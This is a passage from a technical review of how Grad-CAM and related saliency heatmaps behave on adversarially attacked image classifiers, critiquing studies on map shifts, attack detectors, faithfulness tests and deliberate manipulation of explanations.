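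Maps for rival classes often overlap in ordinary networks too. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared the Grad-CAM maps for the two highest-scoring classes on correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They tested whether the brightest 5% of pixels in the two maps typically overlapped by less than half, and found no evidence of this for ResNet-50, VGG-19 or ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. The p-values for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were about 1, which suggests that the typical overlap in those networks was more than half.

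This matters for attacks that push an image into the class the network ranked second. If the clean image's maps for the two classes already look alike, the map for the predicted class may hardly change when the attack succeeds. A study can check for this by comparing the clean image's two maps.

### Choices that can decide the result

Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on methods of this kind and found that evaluation remains fragmented, with different studies using different protocols. For a comparison of clean and attacked images to be interpretable, a study has to report at least the following choices:

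- **Class and score.** A study can explain whichever class the network predicts for each image, or keep to the original or target class throughout. In the first case, the channel weights change along with the prediction, so the map can change even if the features barely do. Keeping the class fixed in a network with average pooling also fixes the weights at the last layer, so only the features can change the map. The study also has to state whether it used a logit, a probability or a margin, since some Grad-CAM software uses probabilities.
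- **Layer.** Williamson and colleagues found that the maps for the top two classes did differ in DenseNet-201 when they used its last convolutional layer. When they used the normalisation layer just before the average pooling, the difference was no longer significant. They attribute this to sparse, selective activations in the convolutional layer. A simpler explanation may be that this layer produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so its map leaves out most of the features.
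- **Normalisation.** Scaling each map by its own maximum hides any overall loss of support. In the first worked example, the peak of the class 1 map falls from 0.275 to 0.25, but both values become 1 after scaling. In the version where the second channel replaces the first, the class 1 map becomes entirely zero and cannot be scaled this way at all. Using the clean map's maximum for both images would preserve these differences.
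- **Similarity measure.** If a single bright cell moves to a new place, the mean squared error between the scaled maps is 0.5 on a 2-by-2 grid but only 0.01 on a 14-by-14 grid, because nearly all the cells are zero in both maps. The overlap between the bright cells is zero in both cases. A low error can therefore hide a complete change of location, and a study that reports one needs a baseline, such as the error between maps of unrelated photographs.

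## What heatmap studies of attacked networks found

Researchers who compare heatmaps of clean and attacked images disagree about whether the highlighted region moves. Two of the best-known tests used Grad-CAM on the same network, VGG-16, and got opposite results.

### Opposite results on VGG-16

Selvaraju and colleagues attacked a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. Before the attack, VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40. Afterwards it gave "airliner" more than 0.9999, "boxer" 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ and "tiger cat" 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Grad-CAM maps of the attacked image for "boxer" and "tiger cat" each still marked the right animal. They concluded that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

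The ratio of two probabilities determines the difference between their logits, so the "airliner" logit must have exceeded the "boxer" logit by about 46. The boxer logit may not have fallen at all, though. If the attack mainly raised the airliner logit, much of the evidence for a dog could have stayed where it was, and the boxer map with it. That would fit the pattern Chitic and colleagues found just before the logits. The map would also look the same if the evidence for a dog had shrunk evenly to a small fraction of its original strength, because scaling the map hides overall strength.

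The test shows that some evidence for each animal survived in the right place in the last convolutional layer. This slightly favours the decision-space account, though the result comes from one photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues showed no map for "airliner", so their test does not show what the attack added.

In Bany Muhammad and Yeasin's two DeepFool examples, by contrast, the Grad-CAM maps changed, and so did the maps from CNN Fixations, a method that traces strong activations back from the class score to the pixels. They infer from the unchanged Eigen-CAM maps that the attack mainly affects the fully connected layers, but Eigen-CAM maps can stay the same even when the features change greatly.

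They also left out the most useful comparison, a Grad-CAM map of the attacked image for its original class. They don't state which class each map explains, but Grad-CAM users normally choose the predicted class, which the attack had changed. If they did the same, their "before" and "after" maps explain two different logits, and the maps for those logits could already have differed on the clean image.

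The map barely changed under an attack that reached near-certain confidence, but it moved under one designed to be as small as possible. The choice of class can explain this difference, while the strength of the attack can't easily explain it.

### Following both classes

It is better to draw maps for both the original and the wrong class, on both the clean and the attacked image. Xu, Liu and colleagues did this with CAM, an older method that splits a logit exactly by location. In an attack that changed the network's answer from "badger" to "computer", support for "badger" weakened in the region that had most supported it, and support for "computer" grew in the region that most supported that class. They scaled all four maps by the same maximum, so these differences in strength remained visible.

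They also measured how much of each perturbation falls on the brightest 30% of a map, using

score = ‖δ inside the bright region‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂.

Of four attacks tested on ImageNet (5,000 examples per box plot), a sparse attack that perturbs groups of neighbouring pixels scored highest, and iterated FGSM, which changes every pixel, scored lowest. A perturbation of equal size at every pixel would score √0.3, or about 0.55, so only scores well above that suggest that an attack concentrates on the highlighted region.

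Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, proved that a successful attack must change at least one of the two classes' maps. Their proof needs maps whose cells add up to the class's logit, as CAM's do apart from a constant. Let y be the original class, y′ the wrong one, x′ the attacked image and I(x, y) the map of image x for class y. Then

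½ ( ‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, y′) − I(x′, y′)‖₁ ) ≥ ½ ( f_y(x) − f_y′(x) ).

The right-hand side is half the clean image's margin. To succeed, an attack has to reduce the margin to zero or below by lowering one logit, raising the other, or both. When a logit changes, the cells of its map must change by at least as much in total.

Suppose the original class has a logit of 8 and the wrong class has a logit of 2. An attack that raises the wrong class's logit to 9 without changing the original class's logit may leave the original class's map unchanged, but the cells of the wrong class's map must change by at least 7 in total. Someone who checked only the original class's map could therefore miss the attack's effect.

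Boopathy and colleagues confirmed this by designing attacks that fool the network while changing the maps as little as possible. When they penalised changes only in the true class's map, the attack kept that map nearly intact, but the wrong class's map changed more than under ordinary PGD. When they penalised changes in both maps, the combined change stayed large even when they allowed stronger perturbations.

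The theorem gives the feature-space account only limited support. The required change is proportional to the margin, so it is small for an image that starts near the boundary. A map can also meet the requirement by getting brighter in the same place, and scaling would then hide the change completely. The guarantee doesn't hold for VGG-16, because its Grad-CAM maps don't add up to the logit.

A heatmap is even less likely to shift when the true and wrong classes are similar. *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (2019) gives an example in which the saliency maps of a clean image of a red-winged blackbird and its misclassified copy look much alike. If the network recognises both classes from the same part of the bird, its saliency map should stay in much the same place.

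### Attacks on every pixel and attacks on a few

The kind of attack also matters. In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) compared PGD, which changes every pixel slightly, with an attack that changes a few pixels strongly. They drew Grad-CAM maps for three choices of class at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Class that the map explains | PGD | Few-pixel attack |
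|---|---|---|
| Predicted class of each image | Stays in the same region | Moves towards or away from the changed pixels |
| True class | Strongly distorted | Hardly changes |
| Wrong class | Moves close to where the true class's map was | Changes clearly |

A researcher could therefore report from the same PGD images either that the heatmap stayed in place or that the attack destroyed it, depending on which class the heatmap was computed for. With the few-pixel attack, each choice of class leads to the opposite conclusion from the one it gives with PGD.

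Kotyan and Vargas inferred that PGD keeps the region of interest intact and makes the network's intermediate layers lose attention for the correct class. They examined only the last convolutional layer, so the claim about intermediate layers goes beyond their evidence. They also judged the maps by eye and gave no similarity scores. CIFAR-10 objects usually fill much of the picture, so two maps can easily cover the same region.

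Kotyan and Vargas's result for the true class seems to conflict with that of Selvaraju and colleagues, whose map for the boxer survived the attack. The difference may arise because Selvaraju and colleagues used the logit, while Kotyan and Vargas's printed formula uses the probability. A probability's gradient also depends on the other classes. After a strong attack, one wrong class has nearly all the probability, so its evidence is subtracted from the true class's map. That map can collapse even if every feature that supported the true class is still present. If Kotyan and Vargas computed their maps as printed, the distortion under PGD doesn't show that the network lost those features.

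Other localised attacks also tend to move the heatmap for the predicted class. *STROKE* (2026) describes an attack that covers about 2% of an image with thin marks. In several ResNet-50 examples, the highlighted region often shifted away from the main object. These examples were selected and the paper doesn't measure the shift, but they agree with the few-pixel result.

The brightest point of a heatmap is still a poor guide to where the attacker changed the image. *IAP* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM's peak fell outside an almost invisible adversarial patch in 53.70% of the attacked images on ResNet-50, and in more than 70% on every other architecture tested. A small patch would contain few randomly placed peaks, so the 46.30% that fell inside it on ResNet-50 may reflect a real effect of the patch, though some of those peaks may have been there before the attack.

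### Maps that change while the answer stays correct

To show that a shift in the heatmap causes the error, a study must measure how much the heatmap changes both when the network gets the image wrong and when it stays right.

Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, measured the shift in five networks trained to recognise 50 people from the VGGFace2 collection. They made FGSM images with ResNet50 and gave the same images to all five networks. To compare the heatmaps, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures, and converted it into a dissimilarity:

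dissimilarity = (1 − SSIM) / 2.

Identical maps score 0, and maps with an SSIM of zero score 0.5. Chakraborty and colleagues report one set of accuracies for images without preprocessing and another for images with it. They do not state which set matches the heatmaps, so the table gives both, with the unprocessed figure first.

| Network | Dissimilarity, ε = 0.01 | Change in accuracy, ε = 0.01 (points) | Dissimilarity, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
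|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.099 | −0.34 / −1.94 | 0.127 | 89.86% / 84.43% |
| ResNet50 | 0.128 | +1.35 / +0.39 | 0.292 | 70.60% / 75.09% |
| ResNet101 | 0.085 | +1.35 / 0.00 | 0.262 | 61.82% / 77.43% |
| InceptionV3 | 0.161 | 0.00 / −0.39 | 0.296 | 25.33% / 29.96% |
| Xception | 0.162 | 0.00 / +0.78 | 0.280 | 56.41% / 45.13% |

Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that networks fail because the region taking part in the decision shifts. VGG16 fits this well, since it had both the smallest shift and the smallest loss of accuracy at an ε of 0.1. The results at 0.01 don't fit, because the dissimilarity averaged over the five networks had already reached 0.127, half of its value at 0.1, while accuracy had hardly changed in any of them. InceptionV3's dissimilarity was 0.161. The tables give different accuracies for it, but the objection holds with either set of figures, since accuracy either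 stayed at 88.51% or fell from 85.21% to 84.82%.

Large shifts don't predict the size of the failure either. At an ε of 0.1, ResNet50 and InceptionV3 had almost the same dissimilarity, but ResNet50 was right more than twice as often. Between 0.075 and 0.1, InceptionV3's dissimilarity fell slightly, from 0.297 to 0.296, while its accuracy dropped another 10 to 18 points. Chakraborty and colleagues take such differences as a sign that deep networks tolerate a shift better than wide ones. It seems at least as likely that the dissimilarity doesn't measure what causes the errors.

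Averaging over the whole test set mixes images that fooled the network with images that did not. Separating them would have shown whether the maps of the fooled images changed more. A test with random noise would have shown how much any disturbance changes the maps. That test is especially needed here because the FGSM images did more damage to InceptionV3 and Xception than to ResNet50, the network they were designed to fool. Those two networks may just be sensitive to changes of this size, about 25 brightness steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

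Random noise can shift a heatmap. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025) shows Grad-CAM maps from a network trained to resist both attacks and noise, for photographs of a sail, a fishing reel, a dome and a piano. Attacks began to shift the highlighted region in three of the four photographs at an ε of 0.20, and Gaussian noise clearly shifted it in all four at standard deviations of 0.15 and above.

### VGG-16 layer by layer, with a noise baseline

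Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked ImageNet photographs, drew a heatmap at each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, and measured the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked maps. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the perturbation.

Attacks changed the maps more than noise did, especially in deeper layers. The differences were largest in the first layer of each of the fourth and fifth convolutional blocks. Renkhoff and colleagues concluded that these two layers are more susceptible to attack and that an attack can succeed by "compromising" only a few layers.

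Their attack, DLFuzz, is an unusual choice for studying where ordinary attacks act. It maximises

(sum of the top rival classes' scores − the original class's score) + λ × (sum of selected neurons' activations).

The second term rewards the attack for activating more neurons. FGSM and PGD have no such term, so some of the disturbance in the hidden layers may be specific to DLFuzz.

The printed heatmap formula is a more serious problem. It is

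H = R[ sign( ∂J/∂θ_l ) ],

where J is the classification loss, θ_l stands for the layer's weights, and R reshapes and interpolates the result to the size of the image. Grad-CAM uses gradients with respect to the layer's activations instead. The difference matters because weights have no location in the photograph. The first layer of the fifth block has about 2.4 million of them, and each filter slides over the whole image. Stretching their gradients into a picture would not produce a map of image regions. The formula may be a mistake in the write-up, and the sample heatmaps may come from ordinary Grad-CAM code, but the paper's description doesn't define the quantity it reports.

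Renkhoff and colleagues called a layer "compromised" when the similarity between its clean and attacked maps fell below the median similarity for noisy images. Half of the noisy images also fall below that median, so by this definition plain noise compromises a layer half the time, although such noise usually leaves the network's answer unchanged.

A shorter version that Renkhoff and colleagues wrote for a 2022 conference covers 93 successful attacks from 1,000 photographs. It reports a 40% chance of compromising a layer at DLFuzz's standard strength, compared with 50% for noise, and an 80% chance when the perturbation is doubled. The 40% figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that attacked images had noticeably lower median similarities in most layers, since a lower median means that more than half of the attacked images fall below the threshold.

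The longer version also reports that shrinking the perturbation to a quarter of its size changed the maps about as much as doubling or quadrupling it, and more than leaving it unchanged. Renkhoff and colleagues do not explain why the weaker perturbation had a larger effect than the original.

Some attacks made VGG-16 misclassify an image without compromising any layer, meaning that all 13 heatmaps stayed at least as close to the clean ones as the typical noisy map did. So passing the threshold is not necessary for a misclassification and, judging by the noisy images, not enough to cause one. These cases would support the decision-space account if the attacks barely disturbed the features, but the heatmaps can't establish that because they discard most of the features and would miss a large change in the discarded part.

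Even with the correct formula, Grad-CAM would be a poor tool for finding the layer where an attack takes effect, because the gradient at an early layer depends on every later layer. If the attack switches units on or off in the fifth block, the gradient at the second block changes too, and so can its heatmap, even if the second block's activations stay the same. Mikriukov and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the activations directly.

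### How the same kind of change can give opposite heatmaps

In the earlier example, where an attack adds evidence for class 2 in three new cells, the map for the predicted class moves to those cells. The Eigen-CAM map does not move, and neither would a map for class 1. Researchers could therefore report a complete shift or no shift, depending on which map they draw.

If the attack instead puts a value of 11 for class 2 in the top-left cell, alongside the original 10 for class 1, the prediction flips again, but this time every map that was not empty before stays in the top-left cell. The predicted-class map stays in place even though the features moved further than in the first case, by 110% of their original length rather than 69%.

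This probably explains much of the difference between dense and sparse attacks. PGD can alter pixels across the whole object and add evidence for the wrong class where activations are already strong. An attack limited to a few pixels has to act through the parts of the feature maps that those pixels influence most, so the evidence is more likely to appear in a new place. In both cases, the location of the evidence doesn't show how far the features moved.

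Studies can also disagree because they use different layers. Even for a fixed class, the channel weights stay fixed only at the last layer of a network with average pooling. In VGG-16, or at any earlier layer, a map can change because of changes before the chosen layer, after it, or both.

### Heatmaps as attack detectors

If attacks changed heatmaps consistently, one could use the maps to recognise attacked images. Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann (2022) reported considerable success with this on VGG-19 in *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps*. They propagated the activations of the last convolutional layer back to the pixels with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that keeps only positive signals. In their examples, the response covered a small region for clean images and a broader one for attacked images.

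Their detector divides this map into patches of 3 by 3 pixels and computes each patch's entropy, which is low when the values in the patch are uniform and high when they vary irregularly. It flags an image if the average entropy exceeds a threshold. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, the results were:

| Attack | Images tested | Share of attacked images detected |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50,014 | 95.4% |
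| DeepFool | 47,858 | 93.6% |
| Boundary attack (uses only the predicted label) | 4,013 | 93.4% |
| Single-step gradient attack | 50,014 | 92.2% |
| One-pixel attack | 50,014 | 91.7% |

The DeepFool result casts doubt on Bany Muhammad and Yeasin's inference. Eigen-CAM maps of two DeepFool images looked unchanged, but Amirian and colleagues could use guided backpropagation maps to detect more than 90% of tens of thousands of DeepFool images. Both methods start from the activations of the last convolutional layer and use no class score. However, Eigen-CAM keeps one dominant pattern on a 14-by-14 grid, while guided backpropagation produces a full-resolution map in which fine irregularities remain visible.

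However, those irregularities may not be in the last layer's features. The backward pass runs through every earlier layer, so the map can also pick up disturbances near the pixels. Amirian and colleagues did not test whether random noise also raises the entropy. Their detector clearly separates clean images from attacked ones, but it may not separate attacks from harmless noise.

In January 2026, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2026) reported that a different detector, *NoiseCAM* (2023), failed at that harder task on German traffic signs. NoiseCAM uses two relatives of Grad-CAM, one that assigns each channel a single weight for the whole image and one that weights each location separately. It subtracts the second set of weights from the first, on the theory that what remains comes from the perturbation. The classifier under attack was a small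 convolutional network with 90.3% accuracy on 32-by-32-pixel images.

The headline result is that NoiseCAM identified attacks in about 53% of cases. With the threshold at the median score for noisy images, the rule that Renkhoff and colleagues used, the results were worse:

- The accuracy was 44.0%, less than a coin toss would achieve on a balanced test.
- The detector caught 38.1% of the attacked images, and 43.2% of the images it flagged were attacks.
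- The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.392. This is the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random unattacked one, so 0.5 means guessing.

These figures imply that half the test images were attacked and that the detector flagged about 50% of the unattacked ones. It was more likely to flag an unattacked image than an attacked one. Its AUC was below 0.5, so reversing the rule would have worked better, though still not well.

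With thresholds chosen on separate validation images, detection accuracy against FGSM was 51.8% to 52.9% and the AUC was 0.52 to 0.53. As the attack strength ε rose from 0.01 to 0.10, the share of attacks detected fell from 45.2% to 32.3%, even though FGSM fooled the classifier more than 90% of the time at the higher strengths. In the example pictures, the heatmaps of attacked images still followed the shape of the sign and were only fainter and slightly more diffuse.

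A simple detector based on the network's confidence did much better, with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.83. It caught more than 90% of attacks but also raised many false alarms, so its overall accuracy was 57.1% to 67.1%. The network's output therefore contained the information needed to detect many of the attacks, and the heatmap had lost most of it.

The results also varied by traffic sign. At an ε of 0.10, the AUC was between 0.73 and 0.76 for the three easiest classes, including the 60 km/h limit and "no passing", but around 0.35 or lower for "road work", "keep left" and the 20 km/h limit. Low resolution probably contributed to the poor overall result, so that result doesn't rule out better performance on larger photographs.

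*CausAdv* (2024) reports more promising results with heatmaps drawn from the filters that have the greatest causal importance for a class. In its examples, these maps were coherent for clean images and seemed meaningless for attacked ones. That is a visual judgement on selected cases, and the attacks were not designed to control the heatmap. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) and *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) demonstrated attacks that mislead the classifier and control its heatmap at the same time.

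### Removing the highlighted object

Researchers can also use a heatmap to decide where to intervene. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (September 2026), Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues used Grad-CAM "only as a qualitative localization tool" and tested a region's importance by removing it. Their attacks generate a new image in which the main subject stays recognisable and a second object, the "carrier", appears in the background. For example, to make a ResNet-50 classify a picture of a teapot as a castle, they added a castle behind the teapot. The Grad-CAM map for "castle" was brightest mainly on the added castle.

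They then painted the visible part of the carrier white in images from one version of the attack. The target class's logit fell in 1,143 of 1,163 images. Of the 1,130 attacks that had succeeded, 597 (52.8%) no longer produced the target class. A heatmap alone could not provide such direct evidence that the carrier region contributed to many of the wrong answers. Whitening an area of the same size elsewhere in the background would have shown how much of the effect came from covering any part of the image.

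Nearly half of the attacks still worked without the carrier, so changes elsewhere in the image must have been enough. A bright region on a heatmap also does not prove that an attack succeeded. In another example, the attack was meant to make the network label a picture of a cat "ambulance", with a minivan as the carrier. The map for "ambulance" was concentrated on the minivan, but the network ranked that class only third.

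These carriers are visible objects, so the result doesn't apply directly to a faint perturbation spread across the whole photograph. Painting a region of such a photograph white would remove the original evidence along with the attack. Xu, Liu and colleagues' method is a better test for that case because it restores the clean pixels one block at a time, which removes only the perturbation.

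## Whether a heatmap reflects what the network uses

Comparing the heatmaps of clean and attacked images is informative only if the bright regions are the ones the network relied on. Researchers call such a heatmap faithful. They don't know the correct heatmap for a real network in advance, so they test faithfulness indirectly, by scrambling the network's weights, building networks that ignore part of the image, or deleting the pixels that a heatmap highlights. Grad-CAM has done better than many other methods in some of these tests and poorly in others.

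### Scrambling what the network has learned

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the learning disappears. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into three tests:

- They replaced the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output and working down until nothing learned remained.
- They randomised one layer at a time and left the others alone.
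- They shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones.

Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the weights or labels did. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. This adds to the doubt about Amirian and colleagues' attack detector. Because it relies on guided backpropagation maps, it probably responds more to pixel disturbances than to changes in learned features.

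The tests also showed that judging maps by eye is unreliable. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, produced a map of a bird that still showed its outline after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. Yet the signs of the map's values had stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as randomization began.

Grad-CAM's result depends on the measure of similarity. On Inception v3, the structural similarity (SSIM) between its maps before and after randomisation was about as high as for the two methods that failed. Chakraborty and colleagues used SSIM to compare the maps of clean and attacked images, so a high SSIM in such a study is weak evidence that the network still uses the same features. Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless pictures would also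 pass.

Failing a sanity check may be weaker evidence against a saliency method than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. In an ordinary photograph, a trained network and a random one may both respond most to the only prominent object. The paper therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in trained networks and passed the check because its maps for random networks were visibly different.

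*SVD-Fusion CAM* (November 2026) compared heatmaps from several methods before and after randomisation left a network unable to classify anything. The correlation between the two maps was 1.000 for Eigen-CAM, 0.920 for LayerCAM, 0.683 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.487 for XGrad-CAM (two variants of Grad-CAM), and lower for the other gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM. The paper concludes that Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM maps mostly reflect the structure of the image. However, if the randomised layers all come after the layer Eigen-CAM uses, its map cannot change, which would be a simpler explanation for a correlation of exactly 1. Under either explanation, an Eigen-CAM map can stay the same when the classifier stops working, which further weakens Bany Muhammad and Yeasin's inference from two unchanged maps.

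### Regions the network cannot see

Draelos and Carin had shown that Grad-CAM's single weight per channel can make it highlight places that did not support the class.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a variant of VGG-16 on ImageNet with a last convolutional layer of 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting that layer's lower nine rows to the first fully connected layer. The upper five rows still depend on much of the photograph, but the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows cannot influence the output. The network classified 66.5% of test images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design with no weights zeroed.

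They then made two sets of 100 images, each image showing two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one mostly in the unseen strip. For each heatmap they computed

μ = ‖map inside the unseen strip‖₂ / ‖whole map‖₂.

A faithful map would score 0, and an evenly bright map would score √(54/224), or about 0.49. Grad-CAM averaged 0.227 on one set and 0.216 on the other, so it favoured the visible part of the image. Eigen-CAM averaged 0.517 and 0.558, so it gave the hidden strip at least as much weight as an evenly bright map would.

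A theorem by Taimeskhanov and colleagues may explain why this happens. They analysed an untrained network with one convolutional layer and a linear head that ignores the lower half of the feature maps. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image contains nonzero pixels, including in the ignored half.

HiResCAM, which weights every location separately, scored exactly 0. However, it left 61% of the image blank, including areas that influence the network through the upper rows. This happened because enlarging a 14-by-14 map doesn't account for how much of the photograph each cell draws on.

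This failure can't occur at the last layer of a ResNet, where average pooling gives every location the same weight. But the heatmap studies that disagree most about attacks used VGG-16, where a perturbation could move the Grad-CAM map by changing activations that the head hardly uses.

### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what anyone can infer from an explanation about how a model would respond to a changed input. In their paper, a "feature" is one input value, such as a pixel. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

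- **Completeness.** The scores of all the inputs add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, such as a black image.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method from game theory, have both properties. Suppose someone uses such scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has near an image, for example whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the output. The theorem states that, over all the models in question,

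sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where the two terms are the worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour correctly. Guessing already achieves a sum of 1.

Two models with a single input x show the problem. The current value of x is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and keeps rising. Model B's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. Completeness requires the score for x to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

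The theorem assumes that the input can vary within some interval, with part of the baseline lying outside the range of changes the user cares about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the image doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. This is true of ReLU networks of moderate size but not of linear models, for which most methods give the right answer.

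Bilodeau and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, and the theorem as stated does not cover it. At the last layer of a ResNet, Grad-CAM explains only a linear head, which is the easy case. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that plain gradients, which don't use a baseline, correctly detect whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in an input.

Their experiments are less reassuring about changes of realistic size. They trained ten convolutional networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range. All five methods tested, including integrated gradients, SHAP and plain gradients, predicted the effect about as well as guessing. Predicting the effect of one pixel is a harsh test, and a map could still identify a larger region that matters. But the results are a reason not to assume that the gradient at a clean image predicts what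 happens at an attacked one.

They recommend measuring the model's response directly. For ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, with no false alarms, more than 90% of cases where a 5% change in the pixels shifts the output by more than 1%.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The only assumption is that equally good models can rank the inputs differently. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the result is a reason not to generalise from one network's heatmap to another's. It matters less for comparing clean and attacked images in the same network.

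### Changing the image to change the map

An attacker can also aim at the explanation and leave the prediction alone. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise D( I(x), I(x + δ) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged predicted class,

where I is the map and D measures how much it changes. They attacked simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences in activation back from the output to the pixels. The test used SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier, on 512 photographs that it classified correctly.

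Attacks that changed the image by up to 8 brightness steps altered the maps drastically, while the predicted class stayed the same and the confidence barely changed. In one example, the map's bright area shifted from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Even random noise of the same strength left less than 30% of the map's 1,000 brightest pixels in place, though the attacks disrupted the maps far more.

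They also used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to compare the direction in pixel space that changes the heatmap fastest with the direction that changes the class score fastest. These directions can be at right angles, so a perturbation may change the heatmap without affecting the decision. How much the heatmap changes under an ordinary attack therefore doesn't necessarily reflect how the attack succeeded.

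Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by making an image produce a map of their choice. They minimised

‖h(x + δ) − h_target‖² + γ ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the map, g is the network's output and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. They used VGG-16, 100 images for each of six explanation methods, and the map of another photograph as the target. A picture of a dog, for example, received the explanation that belonged to a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the typical change in the output was about 0.001.

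Their explanation is curvature. All the images to which a network gives the same score for a class form a surface, and the gradient at each image is at right angles to it. Moving along the surface keeps the score constant, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. On a circle of radius 10, a step of 0.1 turns it by about 0.6 degrees, while on a circle of radius 0.1 the same step turns it by 57 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most

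largest curvature × distance along the surface,

for networks with softplus activations, which are smooth versions of ReLU. The limit on the curvature shrinks as the activations become smoother. When they recomputed the manipulated maps with much smoother activations, the original explanations reappeared. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map too, but with less success.

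Ghorbani and colleagues defend the methods they attacked, attributing the fragility to the network. They argue that a gradient map correctly measures how sensitive the network is at a given image, and that this sensitivity changes when the image is altered.

That defence also applies to Grad-CAM, which neither team attacked. At the last layer of a network with average pooling, a change in the map for a fixed class is evidence that the features changed, but not that the decision did.

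### Changing the weights to change the map

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, left the images alone and retrained the network. They added a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

classification loss + λ × (distance between the network's maps and the desired ones).

One of their manipulations was designed to move the map to the frame of the image, another to dim its brightest pixels, and a third to push its centre away from its original position. The table shows the network's accuracy after each manipulation and how often each succeeded against Grad-CAM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, by thresholds the researchers chose.

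| Manipulation | VGG19: success | VGG19: accuracy | ResNet50: success | ResNet50: accuracy | DenseNet121: success | DenseNet121: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.4% | – | 76.1% | – | 74.4% |
| Move to the frame | 89.2% | 71.5% | 97.3% | 74.2% | 81.8% | 73.7% |
| Dim the brightest pixels | 96.0% | 72.1% | 99.9% | 74.7% | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| Shift the centre | 81.0% | 70.6% | 67.3% | 74.7% | 72.7% | 72.4% |

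A fourth manipulation swapped the heatmaps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in images that contained both. It succeeded against Grad-CAM in ResNet50 for 76.0% of elephant heatmaps and 87.5% of fire truck heatmaps, but it almost never worked in DenseNet121.

After retraining, the manipulated DenseNet121 still relied on the regions highlighted in the original network's map, so its new map was wrong. Heo and colleagues tested this by removing pixels from 10,000 images in the order of importance given by each map. Following the original network's map damaged the predictions of the original and manipulated networks almost equally. Following the manipulated network's map did less damage than removing pixels at random.

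Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, controlled VGG-16 even more closely by editing it directly. They added a 513th feature map to the last convolutional layer, filled it with the picture they wanted Grad-CAM to show, and made its gradient large enough to outweigh the other 512. Accuracy stayed at 71.59% whether the heatmap was blank, a smiley face or a random pattern that varied with the input. A fourth version gave normal heatmaps unless the photograph contained a small smiley sticker, which the heatmap then highlighted.

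The random-pattern version shows how a channel can dominate a heatmap and have almost no influence on the output. It adds the same amount to every logit:

0.01 × (the fractional part of 10,000 × the sum of the extra channel's activations).

This can never exceed 0.01, but its slope is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 almost everywhere. Grad-CAM uses only the slope.

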